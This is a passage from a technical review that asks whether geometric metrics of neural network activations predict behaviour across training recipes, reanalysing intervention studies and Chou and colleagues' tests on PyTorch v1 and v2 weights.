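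A metric can predict the response only if the response is a stable property of the checkpoint. To test this, Truong repeated the experiment three times from each of 114 checkpoints, using different batches of data each time. The variance in the response was 0.133 between checkpoints and 0.009 between repeats from the same checkpoint, so checkpoints accounted for about 93% of the total. After 2,000 steps, their share had fallen to 53%.

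Truong then computed 15 metrics at each checkpoint, including the effective rank of the activations and several measures of the weights' singular values and the gradients. The size of the weights, the training loss and the test loss predicted most of the variation in these metrics. The remaining variation still helped predict whether a checkpoint would respond more or less strongly than others with the same random seed, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on seeds left out of the fitting.

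The harder test was to match each checkpoint with one that would respond in the same way, taken from a run with a different seed and a different strength of weight decay. Choosing matches with the 15 metrics as well as the three simple measures made the pairs' responses 16.1% closer than using the simple measures alone.

A placebo nearly matched this modest improvement. Truong kept the part of each metric that the three simple measures could predict and shuffled the rest between runs, which destroyed any further link to the response. Over 100 shuffles, the median improvement was 12.9%, and 30 shuffles equalled or beat the real metrics. Most of the apparent gain therefore seems to come from giving the procedure extra versions of information it already had. Anyone who compares a large set of interpretability metrics with a short list of simple ones risks the same mistake.

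The metrics thus indicated where a checkpoint stood relative to others from the same seed, but Truong could not show that they placed checkpoints from different runs on a common scale. This is limited evidence that the metrics fail across runs, because the test could have missed a weak relation that carries over between them. When Truong added an artificial signal to the metrics, the test detected it reliably only when it was nearly eight times as strong as the signal measured in the real metrics.

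## Changing the metric directly to see whether behaviour follows

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing networks that differ in many ways at once. Changing the metric and measuring the behaviour again is a more direct test of whether the metric affects behaviour. A metric that does is more likely to transfer.

Researchers can change a metric directly by altering the activations or weights of a trained network, or by training a new network with an added loss term that pushes the metric up or down. Altering a trained network shows whether the rest of that network depends on what changed, but not whether a network could have learned to do without it. Training with the loss term can show this, but the new network may differ from the original in much more than the metric.

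Neither method changes only the metric. Effective rank, for example, summarises a table of activations, and many different changes to the table would raise it by the same amount. Some would ruin the network's performance and others would not affect it. An intervention therefore needs a control that makes a similar change without moving the metric.

### Edits that open new routes

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edited activations often fall outside the range that a network produces naturally. This happened with three common editing methods, including in some cases where the edit had the intended effect on behaviour.

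They built a small network to show why this matters. It assigns an input to class A if a score is positive and to class B otherwise. Adding the average difference between A's and B's activations to those of a B input changes the answer to A. But for one of the two B inputs, the whole score then comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. The edit therefore produces the expected answer through a mechanism the network never normally uses, even though the result seems to confirm that this difference is how the network recognises A.

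An edit can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an edit moves the activations from their natural range, and testing the edit in varied contexts. Some departures from that range don't undermine a claim about behaviour, such as changes in directions that have no effect on the later layers.

### Adding noise to raise effective dimension

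In February 2026, Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reported an intervention on *effective dimension*. This is the participation ratio of the variances λᵢ of the activations along their main directions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². Yadav trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to their activations just before the final classification layer. At the highest noise level, the results were:

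| Network | Original accuracy | Original dimension | Rise in dimension | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 86.8% | 9.8 | 219 | 1.5 |
| ResNet34 | 85.9% | 9.2 | 217 | 1.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 88.4% | 10.0 | 666 | 75.7 |

Across 21 measurements, the change in dimension correlated at −0.94 with the change in accuracy, and Yadav concluded that the relationship is causal.

The pooled correlation is weak evidence about how dimension affects accuracy, because the 21 measurements come from only three networks and DenseNet121 accounts for nearly all the variation in accuracy. DenseNet121 lost about 11 points per 100 added dimensions, while ResNet18 lost 0.7. If dimension determined accuracy, these rates should be much closer.

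Noise also raises effective dimension automatically, whatever the network does with its activations. Let D₀ be the dimension without noise, d the number of activations, N the number of pictures used to estimate the dimension, and x the total variance of the noise divided by that of the original activations. For noise of equal strength in every direction,

$$\frac1D\approx\frac{1/D_0+(2x+x^2)/d}{(1+x)^2}+\frac1N$$

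ResNet18 has 512 activations in this layer, and Yadav's standard sample was 2,000 pictures. Setting x to 6.2 reproduces the measured dimension at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.6. Because x grows with the square of the noise, this value also determines the formula's predictions at all other levels. At standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the formula predicts dimensions of 13, 56 and 167, and Yadav measured 13.3, 55.9 and 166.6. The rise in dimension therefore reflects only the amount of noise added.

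The same formula suggests why DenseNet121 collapsed. It has 1,024 activations in this layer, and pure noise would give a dimension of about 677. The measured value was 676, so the noisy activations were almost entirely noise. Accuracy fell to about 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The collapse is more likely to have happened because DenseNet121's original activations were small compared with the noise than because of its many connections between layers. Yadav attributes it to those connections, which could spread small disturbances, but the noise entered after them.

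#### Two controls

A useful control would be to add noise with the same total variance as Yadav's, but with a covariance proportional to that of the activations. Every λᵢ would then grow by the same factor, which cancels in the participation ratio, so the dimension would stay the same. If accuracy still fell, a rise in dimension could not be the cause. This noise would probably do more damage than Yadav's, because it would be concentrated in the directions that carry most of the information about the pictures.

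The opposite control would raise the dimension without changing the output. ResNet18's final layer converts 512 activations into ten class scores, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on any score. Noise confined to those directions would raise the dimension almost as much as Yadav's noise did, without changing any prediction. A higher dimension in this layer therefore can't lower accuracy by itself.

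Yadav ran neither control, but did try four kinds of noise on ResNet18. The correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.91 or stronger for all four, which is unsurprising when more noise both raises the dimension and lowers accuracy. The drop in accuracy for a given rise in dimension depended on the kind of noise. When the dimension rose by about 42, accuracy fell by 0.43 points with uniform noise and 0.86 with dropout.

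Yadav also lowered the dimension by keeping only the main directions. With nine directions in ResNet18, the dimension fell by 1.7 and accuracy hardly changed. With eight, it fell by 2.4 and accuracy dropped by 3 points. Yadav counts this as evidence that causation runs both ways, but accuracy never improved noticeably when the dimension fell. The sudden loss of accuracy at eight directions probably has a simpler cause, since separating the averages of ten classes can take nine.

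The experiment also does not explain the correlation that prompted it. Among 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, Yadav found that *higher* effective dimension went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for size). Among eight language models fine-tuned to judge sentiment, the correlation was −0.96.

### Editing representations of number

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (November 2026) has a better design because its experiments change one geometric property while holding another nearly constant. The researchers showed networks pictures of black and white dots and studied how the activations represented the number of dots and the proportion that were white. They measured the angle between the directions that represent these two quantities, and the *overlap* between the clouds of activations for different combinations of number and proportion.

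They edited the activations of twelve pretrained networks. To change the overlap, they moved each activation vector x towards or away from the average μ_c for its combination of quantities:

$$x^{(a)}=x+(a-1)\,QQ^\top(x-\mu_c)$$

Here QQᵀ restricts the change to the directions that represent the two quantities, and *a* ranged from 0.25 to 4. The averages don't move, so the angle stays the same. A separate deformation changed the angle by up to 15° in either direction and barely changed the overlap.

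More overlap made linear decoders less accurate at reading the quantities from the activations. A larger angle hardly affected accuracy, but it made the two quantities more independent. When the researchers removed the directions for one quantity, the accuracy of a decoder for the other fell less than it did at smaller angles. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

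These results show that the two properties matter for different things, which a correlation across networks could easily have missed. But they concern what a newly fitted decoder can extract, not what the network itself does. The effect of overlap is also almost mathematically necessary. If two clouds have averages one unit apart and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best dividing line classifies 84% of points correctly. Doubling the standard deviation lowers this to 69%, whatever network the points came from.

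#### The relation across training conditions

The researchers then checked whether overlap tracked performance in unedited networks. Pretraining lowered the overlap in all twelve architectures, and lower overlap generally went with better decoding. They also trained one architecture, AlexNet, under several conditions. This table shows the average overlap and how often a decoder got both quantities right, for supervised training and for SimCLR, a contrastive method:

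| Objective | Training data | Overlap | Both quantities right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Computer-generated patterns (shaders) | 0.052 | 12.5% |
| SimCLR | Synthetic images with natural-looking statistics | 0.062 | 12.4% |
| SimCLR | Photographs | 0.065 | 12.3% |
| SimCLR | Gratings | 0.211 | 9.7% |
| SimCLR | Random noise | 0.561 | 2.9% |
| Supervised | Photographs | 0.083 | 17.5% |
| Supervised | Photographs that gain detail and colour during training | 0.084 | 15.5% |
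| Supervised | Photographs with shuffled labels | 0.565 | 1.1% |

Within each objective, lower overlap always goes with better decoding, though some differences are tiny. This pattern doesn't hold across objectives, since the three SimCLR conditions with the lowest overlap all have worse decoding than the first two supervised ones. So even when editing a property affects decoding, ranking networks by that property can give the wrong order if they were trained with different objectives.

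The noise-trained network is a larger exception. It had much greater overlap than the supervised network but scored higher when the cues conflicted, 72.5% against 60.6%. The task was to pick the picture with the higher proportion of white dots, and the cues conflicted when that picture had *fewer* white dots. On pairs where the cues agreed, however, the noise-trained network scored only 52.3%, against 78.9% for the supervised network, and over the whole test it scored 56.4%, against 75.2%.

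A bias towards pictures with fewer white dots would produce this pattern, because it would raise accuracy when the cues conflict and lower it when they agree. Weighting the two kinds of pair equally would largely cancel such a bias, and on that average the noise-trained network scores 62.4% and the supervised one 69.8%. The exception is therefore evidence against overlap as a predictor of performance on conflicting cues, but not as a predictor of how well a network judges proportion overall.

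### Training against class selectivity

The classic experiment with a loss term is Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Many researchers had tried to understand networks through units that respond mainly to one class, such as pictures of dogs. If μ_max is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others, its *class selectivity* is

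$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant. A unit that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5.

Earlier studies deleted selective units from trained networks and got conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos point out that deletion only shows how losing these units affects a network that was trained with them. If several units carry the same information, deleting one may have little effect even when the information is essential. They instead subtracted α times the average selectivity from the training loss, so a negative α discouraged selectivity and a positive one encouraged it. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each value of α.

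For a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, setting the selectivity term's weight α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. Lowering selectivity did not improve the accuracy of a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, but reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

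The networks could have satisfied the loss term by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. A different measure of selectivity fell too.

These experiments show that networks can classify images well with little class selectivity in single units. They don't show that selectivity itself caused the changes in accuracy, because the added loss term also changed other features of the networks. A penalty of similar strength on an unrelated property would help to separate the effect of selectivity from the effects of those other changes. Even if the effect is causal, selectivity would be a poor way to rank these networks by accuracy, because those with selectivity of 0.12 and 0.35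 were equally accurate and those in between were more accurate.

### Regularisers that set structure

Several 2026 papers use extra loss terms, or *regularisers*, to control the geometry of activations. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) applied one to grokking on three arithmetic and permutation tasks. After some ordinary training, the regulariser penalised all variance outside a layer's leading d* directions. On modular addition, simple feed-forward networks generalised after about 7,000 steps instead of 362,000, or 52 times as fast. Transformers generalised only 1.5 to 2 times as fast across the three tasks.

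This is good evidence that the regulariser speeds up generalisation, but weaker evidence that lower dimension is the reason. The best results on modular addition came with d* = 64, in layers 128 units wide, while compression to 8 directions or fewer made generalisation slower and less reliable. In networks without the regulariser, effective dimension had already halved after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, hundreds of thousands of steps before most of them generalised, so low dimension wasn't enough to produce generalisation. The regulariser also brought neighbouring activations much closer together. Because the regulariser penalises variance, a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its activations, which leaves the effective dimension unchanged. Kazanskii accepts that the experiments don't establish dimension as the only cause.

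A regulariser can also fail to change the metric it targets. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) describes SIGReg, a regulariser that encourages activations to spread evenly in all directions. It usually kept effective rank in a healthy range, but in one set of runs the rank stayed low because another part of the loss had a stronger opposing effect. Researchers should therefore measure the metric after training before they draw conclusions from the behaviour.

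A large change in the metric may have little effect on behaviour. In *BRepJEPA* (2026), a study of self-supervised learning on computer-aided design models, SIGReg raised effective rank in one part of the network to 115. The rank was 34 and 37 in two versions without SIGReg, one of which used VICReg's penalties instead. On the task with the clearest difference, the version with SIGReg scored only 1.9 points higher than the one with VICReg and 1.6 points higher than the one with no regulariser.

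### When the metric becomes a training target

Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, compared two regularisers based on a theory of how geometry affects generalisation. The theory predicts that, other things equal, error is lower when two metrics are high. One measures how well the signals for different classes are arranged, and the other measures how well the differences between classes are separated from irrelevant variation. The first regulariser pushed the class signals towards equal size and right angles. The second penalised variation within classes along the directions that distinguish one class from another.

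On CIFAR-100, the first regulariser raised both metrics the most but lowered accuracy, while the second raised them less and improved accuracy. Ranking these networks by either metric would therefore put the least accurate type first.

The second regulariser also helped with corrupted images of blood cells, where accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 57.9% for ordinary weight regularisation and 57.3% for the first regulariser. Kirti and Zylberberg then edited the trained networks to find out why. With ordinary regularisation, 61% of the variation caused by corruption lay in the directions that carried class information, compared with 16% with the second regulariser. Removing the ten main directions of that variation, estimated on separate images, raised the second network's accuracy from 60.9% to 69.3% but lowered the accuracy of the others. Combining a loss term with an edit gives a more convincing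 account of the mechanism than either would alone, though the study used one architecture and three seeds per setting.

The CIFAR-100 result illustrates a general problem with optimising a metric. The loss term becomes part of the recipe and, in Jiang and colleagues' diagram, adds a new way for the recipe to change the metric without necessarily changing behaviour. A high value may indicate useful features in networks trained without the term, but a network trained with it can reach a high value without learning such features. For example, it could raise the effective rank of its activations by adding variation in directions that its classifier does not use, as in the second noise control.

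If a developer adds a term for a metric to the training loss, the metric's earlier validation no longer covers the resulting networks. The same concern applies to training that minimises sharpness and, to a lesser extent, to choosing hyperparameters or checkpoints by a metric. A developer who adds such a term should train networks with it at several strengths, treat them as coming from a new training recipe, and check again whether the metric predicts their behaviour.

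## Taking a metric from controlled experiments to publicly released models

Researchers who train their own networks can decide which settings vary, but anyone choosing among publicly released models has to accept whatever the developers changed. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred small image classifiers and looked for metrics that predicted how well the networks' features would work on classes not included in training. They then applied the most promising metrics to much larger models released with PyTorch, a software library for neural networks.

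The target behaviour was a linear probe's accuracy on the new classes. The metrics used only pictures of familiar classes, so a user could compute them before collecting data for the new task.

### The geometry of a class

The metrics describe a network's features in the last layer before its classifier. Pictures of one class, such as dogs, form a cloud of points there. The class's *object manifold* is this cloud with the space between its points filled in. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary fits between their manifolds.

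In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, such a boundary nearly always exists, so its existence says little about the network. Chou and colleagues therefore measured how far the space can shrink before the boundary disappears. They used a theory called GLUE, short for Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency. It considers random projections of the features onto fewer dimensions, and defines N_crit as the smallest number of dimensions at which the manifolds stay separable at least half the time. A low N_crit means that the classes are easy to tell apart. For P classes,

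$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,\big(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\big)}$$

The *effective dimension* D_eff is roughly the number of directions in which pictures of the same class vary. The *effective radius* R_eff is the size of that variation relative to the class centre's distance from the origin. The *effective utility* Ψ_eff ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when a network has squeezed its classes together more than is needed to separate them.

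All three give most weight to *anchor points*, the parts of a manifold that most constrain the boundary. For a random direction t, let s be a class's anchor point, s₀ the average anchor point and s₁ = s − s₀ the deviation from it. If the classes are unrelated to each other, the measures for one class are

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\mathbb E\left[\Big(\frac{s_1\cdot t}{\lVert s_1\rVert}\Big)^2\right],\qquad R_{\text{eff}}=\sqrt{\mathbb E\left[\frac{\lVert s_1\rVert^2}{\lVert s_0\rVert^2}\right]},\qquad \Psi_{\text{eff}}=\mathbb E\left[\Big(\frac{s_1\cdot t}{s\cdot t}\Big)^2\right]$$

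Suppose two classes have a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9. Then N_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2) ≈ 11. Halving the radius lowers it to 20/(0.9 × 5) ≈ 4.4. With a radius of 0.1 and the same utility, the formula would give 0.2, but separating two classes takes at least one dimension. Utility must therefore fall as the classes shrink towards points, and further shrinking no longer makes them easier to separate.

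By this formula, a lower dimension makes classes easier to separate if the other two measures are unchanged. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), which draws on the same line of theory, also describes small dimension and radius as favourable for classification. But Chou and colleagues found that networks with a higher dimension on their familiar classes did better on new ones.

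### Sixteen settings, one sign

The controlled experiments used nine convolutional networks from five families: three ResNets, three VGGs, MobileNet, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet121. Chou and colleagues trained them on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They trained all nine architectures with SGD and five of them with AdamW as well. For each architecture and optimiser, they combined four learning rates with four strengths of weight decay and trained each combination with three random seeds.

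Every network they kept had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The probes then classified CIFAR-100 images or, in two settings, ImageNet images shrunk to the same size.

A conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlations between each metric and probe accuracy. These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations among networks that share an architecture and an optimiser:

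| Architecture | Test accuracy, SGD / AdamW | Participation ratio, SGD / AdamW | Effective dimension, SGD / AdamW | Effective utility, SGD / AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.17 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.87 |
| VGG19 | −0.96 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.24 | 0.94 / 0.79 | 0.94 / 0.71 |
| MobileNet | −0.89 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.53 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.20 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
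| DenseNet121 | −0.24 / 0.45 | 0.69 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.95 | 0.64 / 0.94 |

Higher test accuracy on CIFAR-10 sometimes strongly predicted worse performance on CIFAR-100. Among VGG19 networks trained with SGD, the most accurate on CIFAR-10 was one of the worst on CIFAR-100. Among those trained with AdamW, choosing the most accurate would have helped a little. Effective dimension had a positive correlation in all 16 settings, which also include other network sizes and ImageNet images, ranging from 0.62 to 0.95. Effective utility did about as well, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.94.

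A much simpler measure, the average distance between two pictures of the same class, was nearly as consistent. It also correlated positively with probe accuracy in all 16 settings, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.92. The average correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.83 for effective dimension, so the more elaborate theory seems to add something, but perhaps not much.

These correlations were measured within training recipes and weren't compared with the effect of the recipe itself. Chou and colleagues don't control for learning rate or weight decay, and the correlation of −0.96 between accuracy on old and new classes suggests that one of these settings may have affected both accuracies. In Kulkarni and colleagues' language models, the correlation between effective rank and loss mostly disappeared after similar controls.

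#### Corrupted pictures

The finding did not extend to every kind of unfamiliar data. Chou and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by noise, fog, pixelation and other corruptions. The classes stayed the same, so the networks could use their original classifiers. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor here, although it didn't always work. The geometric patterns varied with the type of corruption.

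A new set of classes may depend on details that supervised training discarded, whereas adding noise to a picture of a dog doesn't change the class the model has to recognise. Users therefore need to know which kind of change to expect before choosing a metric.

### Twenty pairs of public weights

PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights, here called v1 and v2, for many architectures. The v2 weights have higher ImageNet accuracy, so a user who chooses by that measure always picks v2. Chou and colleagues computed effective dimension and utility for 20 such pairs on ImageNet images, using 50 images from each of two random classes and repeating this 100 times. They predicted that one set of weights would do better on new data if both effective dimension and utility were higher for that set by more than the sum of the two standard errors. Otherwise they made no prediction.

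They then trained linear probes on nine datasets, covering pets, flowers, food, wild plants and animals, scenes, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions. Three of the pairs show how much the outcome could vary:

| Network | Weights | Effective dimension | Utility | ImageNet | Pets | Plants and animals | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_X (1.6GF) | v1 | 11.35 | 0.935 | 77.0% | 91.9% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
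| | v2 | 9.19 | 0.908 | 79.7% | 92.4% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5% | 92.0% | 32.5% | 27.6% |
| | v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6% | 93.2% | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| Vision transformer (H/14) | v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7% | 96.3% | 59.6% | 46.9% |
| | v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6% | 96.7% | 69.8% | 55.2% |

Chou and colleagues report that the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. This was a harder test than the CIFAR-10 experiments, which varied only the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and seed, because the public recipes also differ in data augmentation, length of training and much else.

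The two percentages cover different sets of models. The paper's text mentions predictions for 15 pairs, but its table lists only 14, which account for the 126 comparisons. The missing pair, a ResNeXt, appears on the poster by Chou and colleagues. The metric was right for that pair on five of nine datasets, and including it gives 97 of 135, or 72%. The 37% matches 67 of 180 comparisons, so it appears to cover all 20 pairs. For the 14 pairs in the table, choosing v2 would have been right in 40 comparisons, or 32%.

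Chou and colleagues' rule made a prediction for 15 of the 20 pairs. In the other five, v2 won about half of the 45 comparisons, so neither set of weights was clearly better overall.

### Always choosing v1

Choosing v1 every time is an even simpler rule than choosing by ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues don't report how well it does, but this can be calculated from the accuracies in their table. The counts below are recalculated from that table, with the one exact tie counted as an error, as they appear to have done.

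| Networks | Pairs | Metric right | Always choosing v1 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets, ResNet-152 and MobileNetV3 | 10 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 1 | 8 of 9 (89%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Three vision transformers | 3 | 12 of 27 (44%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| All | 14 | 92 of 126 (73%) | 85 of 126 (67%) |

The metric and the simple rule give the same answer for 13 of the 14 pairs, so the metric's whole lead of seven comparisons comes from Wide ResNet-50-2. Without the transformers, the metric is right in 80 of 99 comparisons (81%) and the simple rule in 73 (74%).

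The metric still has some use, because someone could only know to always choose v1 after seeing the results, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments had already indicated that higher dimension and utility were better. A user who relied on those experiments would have avoided v2 in ten convolutional pairs where it had higher ImageNet accuracy, and would usually have been right.

#### One change of recipe, repeated

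The agreement between the two rules is less surprising given how the weights differ. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the new recipe, which was developed on a ResNet-50. The old recipe trained for 90 epochs with simple augmentation. The new one trains for 600, uses a fifth of the weight decay and averages the weights during training. It also blends images together, erases parts of them and softens the labels to make the network less confident. Together with a change in how images are resized for testing, the new recipe raised the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 80.9%.

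The developers then applied the recipe to other networks. The new ResNet-152 weights use it, and the v2 weights for *regnet_y_16gf* use a modified version, according to PyTorch's documentation for that model. The ten pairs in the first row of the table are therefore largely one experiment repeated on similar architectures. If the new recipe lowers both effective dimension and performance on new classes, every pair will seem to confirm the metric, as in the invented pool where the recipe label outperformed the metric.

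Wide ResNet-50-2 is the most interesting case because the recipe label leads to the wrong prediction. PyTorch's *wide_resnet50_2* documentation confirms that the v2 weights also use the new recipe, yet they had a higher effective dimension than v1 and did better on eight of the nine datasets. The old weights may explain the exception, since PyTorch's *Wide ResNet* page says they were trained at reduced numerical precision with a learning rate that periodically jumps back up, which differs from the old ResNet-50 recipe. Effective dimension still correctly predicted which weights were better, but this is a single pair of networks, and the results on the nine datasets are not independent.

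#### Which datasets went wrong

Most of the metric's errors on the ten similar pairs came from a few datasets. The metric was right for all ten pairs on flowers, food, cars, aircraft and skin lesions, and for nine on wild plants and animals. It was right for six on textures, five on scenes and only two on pets.

Classifying pets is hardly a new task for these networks, because ImageNet already includes more than 100 dog breeds. If the new recipe makes features more specialised for ImageNet, it should improve performance on pets and reduce it on other tasks, which is roughly what happened. On scenes, the v1 weights did better for the five smallest networks and worse for the five largest, so the effect of specialisation may also depend on network size.

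Chou and colleagues similarly propose that low dimension and utility are signs that a network relies on a few *shortcut* features. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail on a cow on a beach. Their experiments do not identify any such features in the networks, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

The probes may also contribute to the differences. Chou and colleagues trained every probe with the same learning rate for the same number of epochs. Two sets of weights can produce features on different scales, so the same learning rate might suit one set better than the other. Tuning the probe separately for each model would show whether the gaps, which reach 17 points on aircraft, come from the features themselves.

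### What changed in the transformers

The paper refers to a table for the main differences between the public recipes, but that table lists settings from the CIFAR-10 experiments. PyTorch's documentation does give the differences, and for the vision transformers, the difference is not between an old and a new recipe.

Both sets of weights come from SWAG, a project that trained networks to predict the hashtags attached to a very large collection of pictures (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022, *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*). According to PyTorch's *vit_b_16* documentation, the weights that Chou and colleagues call v1 are the unchanged SWAG network with a linear classifier for ImageNet added on top. The v2 weights come from training the whole network further on ImageNet.

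So v1's features had never been trained on ImageNet labels. If the metric is computed on ImageNet pictures, only v2 is measured on classes it was trained to separate, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments always measured networks on their own training classes. A higher dimension for v1 may only mean that it had not been trained to compress the ImageNet classes.

The metric predicted that v1 would do better than v2 for all three transformers. This was right on seven datasets for the smallest (B/16), four for L/16 and one for the largest (H/14). The reversal is clearest on the aircraft dataset, where v2 was 7 to 17 points worse than v1 in the ten convolutional pairs but 7 to 10 points better in the transformers. A larger gap in the metric did not make the prediction more reliable. L/16 had the largest gap in effective dimension of any pair, 9.56 against 6.49, and the prediction was still wrong on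 most datasets.

Image size may have contributed. PyTorch specifies images 224 pixels wide for the smallest transformer's v1 weights and 384 for its v2 weights, but Chou and colleagues describe using 224 throughout. If the v2 networks did receive larger images, the extra detail could have helped them tell similar aircraft apart.

Grouping the pairs by what changed leaves about three independent tests. The metric succeeded when PyTorch's new recipe replaced either PyTorch's usual old recipe or Wide ResNet's. It failed overall when networks were trained on hashtags and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. A coin toss would succeed in at least two of three tests half the time. The results are encouraging for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, but they provide very little evidence of how often the metric would work after an untried change of recipe.

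### Other metrics and full fine-tuning

In the public test, some alternatives did slightly better than the main pair of metrics, effective dimension and utility. Chou and colleagues also tried the participation ratio, the distance between pictures of the same class, and two measures of how far the features have collapsed, alone and in pairs. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%, though these percentages aren't strictly comparable because each combination makes predictions for a different set of models. If most of the model pairs differ by the same change in training recipe, any metric that this change moves in the right direction will score well.

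The advantage of one set of weights over another also depends on how people use them. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars instead of training only a probe, v1 and v2 reached similar accuracy, though some v1 networks learned faster at the start. The metric is therefore more relevant to someone who plans to keep the features frozen, or who can fine-tune only briefly, than to someone who will retrain the whole network.

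### Why lower dimension sometimes helps

These results seem to contradict the finding that, across 260 vision models, those with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. However, intrinsic dimension is calculated without class labels, whereas effective dimension measures variation within classes.

The metric's usefulness also depends on the target behaviour. A network that gives every sports car nearly the same features will be good at recognising sports cars but bad at telling makes apart, which the car dataset requires. A network with low dimension on the old classes can therefore perform well on those classes and poorly on new ones.

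Compactness still helps when it is measured on the *new* classes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, examined networks whose features had changed to an extreme degree during training. These networks failed on CIFAR-100, even though their accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not show the same decline. The CIFAR-100 classes had become more spread out relative to their centres, and the spread was more closely aligned with the directions of the centres. A network can therefore compress the classes it was trained on while unfamiliar classes become harder to separate.

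The relationship can also reverse depending on which models are compared. Untrained networks have very high effective dimension and poor features because they have not learned which differences between pictures to ignore. Chou and colleagues compared only trained networks with similar accuracy on their original task. Among these networks, a lower dimension was more likely to mean too much compression. If they had also included badly trained networks, lower dimension could easily have gone with better performance.

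The amount of labelled data may matter for the same reason. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes a theory developed with SueYeon Chung, one of Chou's coauthors. The theory predicts that compressed representations work best when a learner has few examples of a new task, and that more detailed ones become better as examples accumulate. Chou and colleagues trained their probes on the new datasets' training sets, which contain thousands of pictures. With only a handful of pictures per class, the weights with lower dimension might work better.

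## Applying a metric to a model trained by a new recipe

Someone deciding whether to use a model may need to know whether a metric that predicted the behaviour of earlier models still works on one trained differently. Hospitals face a similar problem with clinical prediction models, formulas that estimate a patient's risk of illness or death from facts about the patient. Medical statisticians have long studied what to do when a hospital wants to use a formula developed at another. Much of their procedure also works for metrics, though some of its assumptions are hard to meet.

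Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a model can pass many tests and still fail in the next hospital, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. One of their examples is a formula for predicting deaths from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. When a patient who died was paired with one who survived, the formula gave the higher risk to the one who died 77% of the time on average, but the 95% range for a new group was 63% to 87%. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model locally before using it.

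### Listing what has changed

The first step is to compare the new recipe's objective, data pipeline, optimiser, hyperparameters and stages with the range on which researchers tested the metric. If it is unknown whether a part falls inside that range, it is safest to treat it as outside. The comparison should also cover the architecture, the model's size and how the metric is computed, including the layer and the input data. It should include combinations of settings too, because researchers may have tested high learning rates and weak weight decay separately but never together.

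Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, offer a way to work out which differences matter. They draw a causal diagram and add an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between two populations. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. For a metric, the two populations are networks trained by the old recipes and networks trained by the new one. The most favourable diagram is this:

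```
change of recipe  --->  metric  --->  target behaviour
```

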